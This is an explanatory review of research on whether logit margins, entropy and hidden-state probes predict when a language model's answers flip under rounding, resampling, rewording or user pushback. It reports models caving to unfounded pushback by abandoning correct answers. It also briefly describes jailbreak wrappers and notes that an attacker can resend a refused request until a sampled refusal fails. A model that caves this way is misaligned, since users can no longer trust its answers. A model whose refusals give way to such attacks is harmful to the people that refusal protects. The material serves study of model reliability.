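# Do internal signs of indecision predict when a language model's behavior will flip?

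## What counts as indecision inside a model, and what counts as a flip?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Whether it is answering questions, reading medical images, writing code or screening out dangerous requests, the same model can give one answer now and a different one a moment later. The change may follow a reworded question, a second attempt at the same question, or an objection from the user, and sometimes it follows nothing the user could see. Researchers have looked for warning signs of these reversals in the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, such as near-ties between candidate answers or patterns in its intermediate layers. How well these signs predict reversals depends heavily on which number researchers read, when they read it, and what they count as a reversal.

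### From scores to a chosen word

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each new token the model computes a raw score, a *logit*, for every entry in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of just four words. After the phrase "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax makes these 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

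A rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it picks "all". Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up a third of the time. The software divides every logit by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 59%; at 0.1 it reaches 95%; at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. "Temperature zero" is the usual name for greedy decoding. The model takes each chosen token as input before scoring the next, so one different token early in a reply can change everything after it.

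### Margin, confidence and two kinds of entropy

The *margin* is the gap between the two highest logits:

$$m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

In the four-word example it is 0.3. A margin near zero is a near-tie.

*Confidence* is the probability $c = p_{\hat a}$ that the model assigns to the answer it gives, $\hat a$. The word is also often used for verbal confidence, which is the model's rating of its own answer in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked models to rate their earlier answers this way, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The rating is more text generated by the model, and it need not agree with the probability.

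*Token entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are over the whole vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The four-word example has an entropy of 1.21 nats, and the maximum for four words is 1.39. For a longer reply, researchers commonly average the entropy over all its token positions, as in *LProp* (2026).

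For a yes/no question, softmax depends only on the margin $m$ between the two logits, and the leading option gets probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. If "yes" leads by 0.2, the model gives it about 55% and "no" about 45%, and the entropy is 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two options. If "yes" leads by 4, the split is about 98% to 2% and the entropy falls to 0.09 nats. Greedy decoding prints "yes" both times, so a user who sees only the printed word cannot tell the two cases apart.

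With only two options, margin, confidence and entropy all depend on a single probability, so they rank cases in the same order. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) makes this point about margin and entropy for yes/no questions on chest X-rays. With more options, the two measures can rank cases in opposite orders. If one token has 50% probability and fifty others have 1% each, the margin is 3.9 and the entropy is 2.65 nats. If two tokens have 50% each, the margin is zero and the entropy is only 0.69 nats. The second case is therefore more undecided than the first by margin, but less undecided by entropy.

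*Answer entropy* takes more work, because someone has to ask the question many times. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put each multiple-choice question to open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 100 times at temperature 1, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 50 times. They then took the share $\hat p(a)$ of runs that ended in each answer $a$ and computed

$$H_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_a \hat p(a) \ln \hat p(a)$$

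Guo and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so their results are in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats. If 70 of 100 runs end in A and 30 end in B, the answer entropy is 0.61 nats, or 0.88 bits.

Indecision is harder to measure in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. The usual remedy is to group the sampled replies by meaning before computing the entropy. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other.

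### Hidden states and probes

A language model computes its logits last. Before that, each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called the *hidden state* at that layer and token position. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examines a 2.6-billion-parameter model in which each of these vectors has 2,048 entries.

People can't interpret such a vector just by looking at it, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier. They collect hidden states from many cases, label each case by whether the answer later flipped or held, and fit one weight per entry of the vector. For a new case, the probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by its weight in $w$ and adds the results. It then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, $\sigma(w^\top h)$, using the same S-shaped function $\sigma$ that turned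 a two-option margin into a probability. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines the linear probe this way. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, since it detects something about the computation from outside. Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe found.

### What "indecision" refers to

Indecision here means a measurable state: a small margin, low confidence, high entropy, or a probe score associated with past flips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the word in a similar sense in *When Modalities Conflict*. They showed vision-language models a picture and a text that contradicted each other, such as a red square with a sentence implying that the square was blue. They then applied the model's final scoring step at every layer to see which answer was leading. When one source was clearly easier to interpret, the leading answer in one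 model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, switched between the two colors an average of 0.71 times across the layers. When neither source was clearly easier, it switched 1.43 times, and the logit gap stayed close to zero for many layers. Zhang and colleagues call this numerical indecision and treat it as the cause of the switching. The term is fine as a description, but the causal claim seems a little strong, since a gap that hovers around zero will change sign more often almost by arithmetic.

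None of this implies that a model feels torn. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) labels patterns of internal activity "desperate" or "calm" and shows that they affect behavior, but states that the results leave open whether models feel anything.

### Five disturbances that can cause a flip

A *flip* is a change in the model's answer or decision when the task has not changed in substance. If someone rewords "Is X present?" as "Can you rule out X?", a sound model should switch from yes to no, so that switch is not a flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewrites that reverse the question, as this one does, accounted for 10 of the 114 apparent flips in their main model.

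The weakest disturbance is rounding. Graphics processors keep only a limited number of digits, and the order in which they add numbers depends on what else they are processing, so the same prompt can yield slightly different logits on two runs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran identical prompts 50 times alongside other users' traffic. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the movement was in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding changes a greedy choice only if it lifts a rival token by more than the gap between the two, a condition that *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states formally. The gaps that rounding can overturn are small. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), the largest was 0.375, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12.

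Long replies offer many chances for the text to diverge, though. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the hardware configuration changed, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, decoding greedily in a common 16-bit number format, produced diverging text on over 90% of the problems in a math benchmark. With 32-bit numbers, the figure was 2.2%. Diverging text alone doesn't count as a flip, because two different derivations can reach the same result.

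Resampling means sending the same prompt again with randomness switched on. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting values for the random draw). Another language model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did. Rounding and inconsistent judging probably each explain some of those.

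Rewording changes the input while keeping its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one language model to paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, discarded any paraphrases that failed two automatic checks for equal meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, up to 47% of the questions produced conflicting results across wordings.

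With *pushback*, the user disputes the model's answer. The user can do this without giving a reason or an alternative. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) used only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The user can also propose a different answer. Guo and colleagues let the model choose among four options, then suggested a fifth that was always wrong. GPT-5.4 switched to the suggestion on 17% of medical diagnosis questions and 7% of economics questions. Unlike rewording, pushback presses the model away from the answer it has just given.

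Jailbreak prompts put the most pressure on a model's refusal. They keep the same harmful request but wrap it in wording meant to get past the refusal, such as a role-play scene or a string of characters found by automated search. The attacker can try hundreds of versions and keep the one that works. Faghih and colleagues deliberately excluded such prompts because they were studying ordinary variation in how people phrase things. Larsen raises the possibility that an attacker may not even need to reword the request. If the model's refusal fails on one resample in ten, sending the same request again is enough.

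This ordering reflects how strong each disturbance is and whether it is deliberately targeted, not how often it causes flips. Lee's challenge made Qwen3-4B abandon 13.6% of its correct answers when the model had room for a full reply, which is lower than the share of requests that flipped in Larsen's resampling. The tasks and models differ too much for this comparison to mean much.

### A flip is not an error

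A stable answer isn't necessarily correct, since a model can give the same false answer under every wording, and asking again won't reveal the error. A model can also answer correctly and then change its answer when the question is reworded. Before any fine-tuning, the X-ray model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested answered 78.7% of 861 questions correctly, yet on 74% of them at least one rewording changed its answer. These groups must overlap, so on at least half of the questions the model was right but contradicted itself under some rewording.

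Flips can also cancel out in average accuracy. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and took a majority vote over the wordings. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by half a point, but on 16% of the questions the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording.

Some flips are improvements. Under Lee's challenge, with room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. *Caving* refers only to harmful flips, in which a model abandons a correct answer after pushback that brings no new evidence. Guo and colleagues count every switch, whether or not the first answer was right, so their rates and Lee's measure different things. Because flips and errors are different, a signal can also be good at detecting errors but poor at detecting flips, so each ability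 has to be tested separately.

### Scoring a warning sign

Most studies grade their signals by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case that flipped has a higher signal score than a randomly chosen case that held. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

Suppose five answers have token entropies of 0.69, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.09 nats, and the ones at 0.69 and 0.40 later flip. Pairing each flipping answer with each of the three stable ones gives six pairs. The answer at 0.69 has higher entropy than all three stable ones, and the answer at 0.40 has higher entropy than all but the one at 0.55. The flipping answer has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

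AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An AUROC of 0.83 doesn't mean that the signal catches 83% of flips, and it doesn't measure how common flips are. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that a second X-ray model, again before fine-tuning, answered "yes" to almost 90% of the questions in one dataset. It rarely flipped, and the few answers that did flip were its least confident, so entropy had an AUROC of 0.95 even though the model was clinically useless.

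### Forecast and detection

When a signal is measured matters as much as which signal it is. A *forecast* uses only information available before the disturbance, while a *detection* uses readings from during or after it. Lee's experiment stored hidden states at two points, just before the model's first answer and just after the user's challenge. The second reading is taken before the model replies, and so before any flip, but it counts as a detection because it already reflects the model's processing of the challenge. Anyone who must decide before any challenge whether to release an answer or hand the case to a person (*deferral*) can use only the first reading.

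A signal that seems to precede a model's answer may actually follow it. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper reported a "strictly pre-answer" signal, which a probe read from the text before the model's final-answer line. An audit then found that 56% of the replies had already stated the correct conclusion earlier in their reasoning, so in those cases the probe may have been evaluating an answer already in the text. Kirin reran the test using only the first 48 tokens, and only on replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the token probabilities. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used an even earlier signal, a single hidden state at the last token of a programming task, before the model had written any code. Its probe predicted whether the code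 would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. Both studies predicted correctness and did not test for flips.

Whether a measure counts as a predictor also depends on the disturbance. Answer entropy measured before a user objects can legitimately be used to predict how the model will respond to the objection. When the disturbance is resampling, the same entropy predicts nothing, because it measures the disagreement among samples that counts as flipping.

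## Why should a near-tie make an answer easy to flip?

Suppose a model is about to answer "yes", and the logit for "yes" is 0.2 above the logit for "no". A disturbance to the computation then shifts both logits a little. The answer changes only if the logit for "no" rises by more than 0.2 relative to the logit for "yes".

Let $m$ be the margin before the disturbance and $\Delta$ the change in that margin. The choice flips when

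$$m + \Delta < 0, \quad \text{that is, when } \Delta < -m$$

So the answer flips only if the shift favors the rival and is larger than the margin. In a large vocabulary, a token outside the top two can also win, so the formal condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compares the leader with every other token.

Predicting a flip therefore requires estimating both the margin and the likely shift in the logits. Margin, confidence and token entropy describe the current logits but don't measure how much the next disturbance will change them. A probe trained on past flips could in principle learn something about both, though only for the kind of disturbance in its training data.

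*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), which studies models that produce text by gradually removing noise from vectors, warns that the top-two margin is not a calibrated probability of flipping. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the margins and the shifts by that factor but changes no decision. A margin of 2 in one model is therefore not necessarily safer than a margin of 1 in another. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* tested this multiplication and found that it had no effect on how often outputs diverged.

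### One model on different GPUs

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, because the two small numbers together are just large enough to round up. Adding 1 to 0.0016 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is rounded away when it is added separately.

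Different GPU designs add numbers in different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of math and science problems, using three types of Nvidia GPU. They kept the weights, prompts and software identical and used greedy decoding. They recorded the margin at 2.6 million token positions and compared the margins on two GPUs until the two runs produced different text. They measured margins in nats, because a logit gap equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities.

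The models were usually far from a tie, with a median margin between 4 and 19 nats depending on the model. About 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, which for two options is a split of 52.5% to 47.5% or closer. In 16-bit arithmetic, switching GPUs shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 nats, so only a small fraction of positions was at risk of flipping. But between 31% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark, still produced different text on at least two of the GPUs, because the answers were long and one flipped token is enough to make two runs diverge.

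At the first token where two runs diverged, the median margin was 0.125 nats, about twice the median shift of 0.063. This is plausible because unusually large shifts should cause a disproportionate share of flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, notes that 16-bit logits are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart, so the median shift looks like a single step at the finest spacing. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a margin of 0.125 nats. In the other run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

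Cooper and colleagues then kept the weights in 16 bits but did the arithmetic in 32. The median shift fell to 0.000018 nats between two of the GPU types and to 0.000036 nats in comparisons involving the third. At most 0.51% of problems now diverged, and none did in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Where runs still diverged, the median margin was between 0.000011 and 0.000074 nats. The more precise arithmetic left the models' margins unchanged, to within rounding, but made the shift so much smaller that a margin of 0.05 nats, which had been risky in 16 bits, was now safe.

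### From margins to a flip rate

If margins and shifts are independent, their distributions are enough to predict how often a token will flip. Suppose half of all shifts favor the rival. A shift of size $|\Delta|$ flips the token if it has the right direction and the margin is smaller than $|\Delta|$, so the chance of a flip at any one token is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(m < |\Delta|)\big]$$

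where the average runs over the shifts. Cooper and colleagues found that near zero the share of margins below $x$ grows in proportion to $x$, so that $P(m < x) \approx \rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat depending on the model. Substituting this gives

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$$

A text of $L$ tokens stays the same only if every token does, so the chance that it diverges somewhere is

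$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and the median shift as a rough substitute for the average, $p = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.063 = 0.00315$ for 16-bit arithmetic, or about one token in 320. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of divergence is $1 - 0.99685^{1000}$, or 96%.

| Arithmetic | Median shift (nats) | Chance of a flip per token | Chance that 1,000 tokens diverge | Problems that diverged in the experiment |
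|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.063 | 0.32% | 96% | 31–100% |
| 32-bit | 0.000018 | 0.00009% | 0.09% | 0–0.51% |

The last column covers answers of many lengths and three pairs of GPUs, so it should match the predictions only loosely. Cooper and colleagues compared them properly, using the full distributions. Over 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method in which some text diverged, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. That is respectable for a formula with no fitted constant, given that the measured rates range from 0.08% to 100%. The lowest rates, however, are based on only a few problems.

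Because the frequency of flips is proportional to the size of the shift, making the shift ten times smaller also makes flips ten times rarer. But a few margins will always be smaller than the shift, so no level of precision short of exact agreement is completely safe.

### Do margin and shift really behave independently?

Rounding differences cause shifts of about the same size whether the model is certain or uncertain. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a half-billion-parameter model on prompts one at a time and then in batches of 32, which changes the order of additions on a single GPU. They tested nine possible predictors of the size of the shift, including the token's position in the text and the entropy of the model's probabilities. Only the number format mattered much, and none of the others changed the typical shift by more than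 about 40%. The most uncertain choices had slightly smaller shifts than the most certain ones. Fu and colleagues also found that logits moved by similar amounts whatever the token's probability.

Softmax explains why only middling probabilities seemed to move in Fu and colleagues' data. With two options, a small shift $\Delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the leader's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. The same shift of 0.063 nats therefore moves a 50% option by 1.6 percentage points but a 98% option by only 0.1.

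The assumption that about half of the shifts favor the rival also holds up. Felicio compared 19 models with 802 copies that had been compressed or otherwise altered by rounding, removing or adding noise to some of their weights. Felicio found the same approximate formula for the flip rate, and at near-tied positions a median of 50.4% of the shifts favored the rival. This proportion describes a large collection of cases. The outcome for any single prompt isn't random, because a GPU given the same batch shape repeats exactly the same arithmetic, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out.

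They also found that the number of flips grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shifts. Switching from one 16-bit format to a coarser one made the typical shift eight times larger and raised the number of flips from 45 to 320, about seven times as many. There were no flips in 32-bit arithmetic.

The most direct evidence that the margin matters comes from deliberately changing it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models with a penalty that applied whenever the top two logits were too close. On a set of grade-school math problems, token flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers whose text diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125, because the training made near-ties rarer but didn't reduce the GPU's rounding error.

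### Most near-ties hold

Even here, where the condition works best, a near-tie is a poor reason to expect a flip in any particular case. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the model made 32,640 next-token choices, and batching flipped 62 of them. All 62 had margins below 0.05, but 1,405 choices had margins that small, so 96% of the near-ties did not flip.

The ranking looks much better when measured by AUROC. Every flip was in the lowest band, which held only about 4% of the stable choices, so the AUROC was at least about 0.96. Flips were so rare that even an excellent ranking produced mostly false alarms.

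The margin doesn't show that about half of the rounding shifts in these tests were exactly zero, or that roughly half of the rest presumably favored the leading answer.

### From a changed token to a changed answer

The flip formula predicts when text will diverge, but many divergences leave the answer unchanged. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that replacing only the software routine that computes attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared two 16-bit formats on a programming benchmark and found that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote identical text for only 26% of the problems, but its programs got the same test outcome on 98% of them.

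The same model did worse on math problems. Of 100 problems, it solved 9 only in the first format and 10 only in the second. Its total score rose from 27% to 28%, although almost a fifth of its answers had switched between right and wrong. A stronger model, which solved 66% of the problems, switched on only 2%.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero with 32-bit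 arithmetic.

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, since the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, varied by 1.71 points and 211 tokens on AIME'24. Rounding is more likely to flip a token somewhere in a longer text, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models.

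The choice of margin matters for forecasting because a long answer contains many of them. A near-tie between "know" and "have" early in a derivation may affect only the wording. A model can also state its final number with a huge margin even though a much earlier near-tie determined that number.

### How far the internal state can move

The disturbance that shifts the logits usually starts earlier, in the hidden states. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Token Constraint Bound, a measure of how much the last hidden state can move before the next-token prediction changes significantly.

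The geometry behind it is fairly simple. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $w_i$, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state $h$. The margin between the top two tokens is therefore $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot h$, and the shortest movement of $h$ that brings them level has length

$$d = \frac{m}{\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert}$$

Two predictions with the same margin can therefore differ in how easily they flip. If the vectors of the two competing tokens are far apart, a small movement of the hidden state changes the margin a lot.

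The Token Constraint Bound uses the same ingredients but considers the whole list of probabilities:

$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of the token vectors, and $\epsilon$ is the total change in the probabilities that we tolerate. The denominator measures how much the probabilities change when $h$ moves slightly. It comes from a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small movements. Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1, a very large change for a list of probabilities, so the values are useful for comparing predictions but not as literal distances.

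With only two candidate tokens, the bound reduces to $\epsilon / (\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert)$. It is about 13 times larger for a 98–2 split than for a 50–50 split, so it ranks these two cases in the same order as the margin does. At an exact tie, however, the bound is still well above zero, even though the slightest nudge can change the top token. This is because the bound limits how far the probabilities move, and near a tie a tiny movement is enough to change which token is more likely.

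With many tokens, the two measures can disagree completely. If the model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, every $p_i^2$ is tiny and the bound is large, even when the top token is barely ahead. In Liu and colleagues' data, over 309 varied prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens and −0.40 with the margin. On 360 prompts chosen because the model was confident, its correlation with the margin was 0.62. The bound therefore seems usable for predicting flips only when the model has already concentrated its probability on very few tokens. For an undecided model, $d$ is a better guide.

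### Why rounding is the easy case

Rounding is easier to account for than most disturbances because its shifts are small, have no overall direction, and are about the same size at every token. An engineer can measure that size once for a given model and GPU and then reuse it, which is why Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how unstable a model's output is.

Sampling a token at temperature 1 is mathematically equivalent to adding independent random noise to every logit and picking the token with the highest result. With two options, this noise shifts the gap between their logits by a median of 1.1 nats, about 17 times the 16-bit rounding shift, and is equally likely to favor either option.

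Changing the input can have a much larger effect than rounding. Cooper and colleagues found this by accident, because the standard prompt for one of their models includes the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, divergence rose by up to 37.6 percentage points in set-ups that otherwise showed none. In one word problem from Liu and colleagues, about a man trimming trees, the model answered correctly with a margin of 3.25. After they added the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week, it gave a wrong answer with a margin of 5.23. If the two answers began with different tokens, their logits moved by at least 8.5 nats relative to each other, more than 130 times the median rounding shift. Some of that movement probably came from the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, which the remark could also have changed.

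When disturbances are this large, flips are no longer proportional to shifts. In an extreme case, Felicio found that compression to two bits per weight changed 94% to 100% of token choices, so the original margin could hardly have separated the choices that flipped from those that didn't.

Pushback also has a direction (a user who says "I think it's B" is pushing toward B), so the factor of one half no longer applies. The answer still flips when $\Delta < -m$, because that condition is only arithmetic. Ranking answers by $m$ alone is more doubtful, because it works if every answer receives roughly the same push, and the strength of the push may depend on the question. Suppose an objection shifts an answer with a margin of 4 by −5 and an answer with a margin of 0.5 by −0.3. Only the first answer flips, even though its margin is larger.

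## Does token-level entropy predict disagreement between repeated samples?

When a model answers with a single token, its probabilities already determine how often two samples will disagree. Each draw picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$. Two independent draws both pick it with probability $p_i^2$, so they disagree with probability

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

A model that assigns 90% probability to "yes" and 10% to "no" will give different answers in $1 - 0.81 - 0.01 = 18\%$ of pairs of samples. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, the figure is 49.5%, about the same as for two coin tosses. The calculation must use the probabilities at the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the 90–10 split to 98.8–1.2 and reduces disagreement to 2.4%, while the 55–45 split still produces 48%.

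With two options, disagreement always rises with entropy. With more options, entropy $H$ only sets a ceiling:

$$D \le 1 - e^{-H}$$

An entropy of 0.1 nats therefore limits disagreement to 9.5%. However, higher entropy does not guarantee more disagreement. If one option has 80% and twenty others have 1% each, the entropy is 1.10 nats and two draws disagree 36% of the time. An even split between two options has a lower entropy, 0.69 nats, but two draws disagree 50% of the time.

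The same probabilities can be used to forecast rare answers. If an answer has probability $q$ on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ draws is $1-(1-q)^n$. At $q = 0.1\%$, that is 10% for 100 draws and 63% for 1,000. A tester who draws 100 samples will usually miss the answer, but one who reads $q$ from the model can calculate the 63% chance without drawing any. The same arithmetic applies to someone who keeps resending a refused request. For a long reply, the probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that contain it, and there are too many to list.

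### Why long reasoning loosens the link

Models that reason before answering may write thousands of tokens, each with its own entropy. If we add up the token entropies along each sampled text and average the totals over many texts, we get the entropy of the text as a whole. The final answer is part of the text, so it can't be more spread out than the text is:

$$H_{\text{ans}} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

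The entropy of the answer can't exceed the summed entropy of the tokens, so a low enough sum would guarantee consistent answers. But the sum is usually far too high for this bound to be useful. A thousand tokens averaging 0.3 nats add up to 300 nats, while the answer entropy of a four-option question can't exceed 1.39 nats. Nearly all of the uncertainty in such a text must be about something other than the answer.

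Measuring entropy only at the final answer token can instead miss disagreement between samples. A single token much earlier in the text may already have settled the answer, as with rounding, so two samples can each state a different total with near certainty.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, called such a token a forking token and searched for examples in GPT-3.5. They had the model write one answer to each question. At each position in that answer, they inserted every candidate token that had a probability of at least 5% and let the model finish the text 30 times for each one. A second model extracted the final answers. This used about a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

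One question involved an actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations from each of the first few dozen tokens most often gave the correct final answer, Robin Tunney. Then the model named the actress as Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and almost every later continuation gave her as the final answer. The model's confidence was about 40% when estimated from the first token and about 100% when estimated from the last.

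Some forks had no obvious connection to the answer. In a math problem about electricity whose correct answer was 21, the leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it didn't. The first number is seven times the second, so the parenthesis may have affected whether the model multiplied by the number of days in a week.

Bigelow and colleagues then used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. They found at least one change in 63% of the answers on a task of joining the last letters of four names, 43% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 27% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They found none on a coin-tracking task. They conclude that models are often a single token away from a very different answer, but on six of the seven tasks most answers had no detectable abrupt change.

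They also estimated the chance that a sampled text would avoid every token that substantially changes the outcome. If $h_t$ is the chance of drawing such a token at position $t$, the standard formula for this survival rate is

$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the $h_t$, which would approach 1 in a long text, so its results presumably come from the standard formula instead. As with rounding, small risks at each token accumulate over a long text. The measured averages ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on a set of algebra questions.

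These survival rates are probably too low. The coin task's average survival rate was only 20%, even though its outcomes never changed abruptly. Part of the reason may be that Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled continuation by its probability. Likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample, so weighting them again lets a few dominate the count and makes the outcome look more volatile. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up that uses far fewer samples, warns that real forks are hard to tell from sampling noise by eye. Its statistical model assumes long flat stretches separated by sharp changes, the pattern Bigelow and colleagues reported.

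### Do high-entropy tokens mark the forks?

Locating forks by resampling at every token takes far more compute than sampling the answer a few times. Token entropy could replace this resampling and take much less compute if forks occurred where entropy is high. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) gives some reason to expect that they do. It finds that about 20% of tokens have high entropy and that these often act as forks in the reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from training on those tokens.

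Many high-entropy tokens are connectives such as "wait" and "thus", and the choice between two connectives may not affect the result. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) constructs an example with two uncertain positions. At the start of a new thought, the model is undecided about which connective to use, but the entropy of the content that follows is only 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, where the connectives are settled, the entropy of the content is 1.34 nats. Ordinary token entropy combines uncertainty about connectives with uncertainty about content.

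Averaging entropy over the whole text doesn't separate them either. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, and that most high-entropy tokens are transition words. A high average may therefore reflect little more than a large number of transition words.

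A token's appearance doesn't reliably show whether choosing it will change the answer. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), entropy-based methods flag a choice between "company" and "company's" as a fork. But in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's built-in preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. The dependable test is to insert the alternative token and see where the continuations end, which is the compute-heavy procedure that entropy was supposed to replace.

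Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested directly whether entropy predicts disagreement. They generated one solution to each of 500 competition math problems and measured how much the entropy rose from each token to the next, because entropy itself often stays high for several tokens after a decision. In each solution, they chose five positions from the top tenth of these rises and five from the bottom tenth, then regenerated the rest of the solution 16 times from each position.

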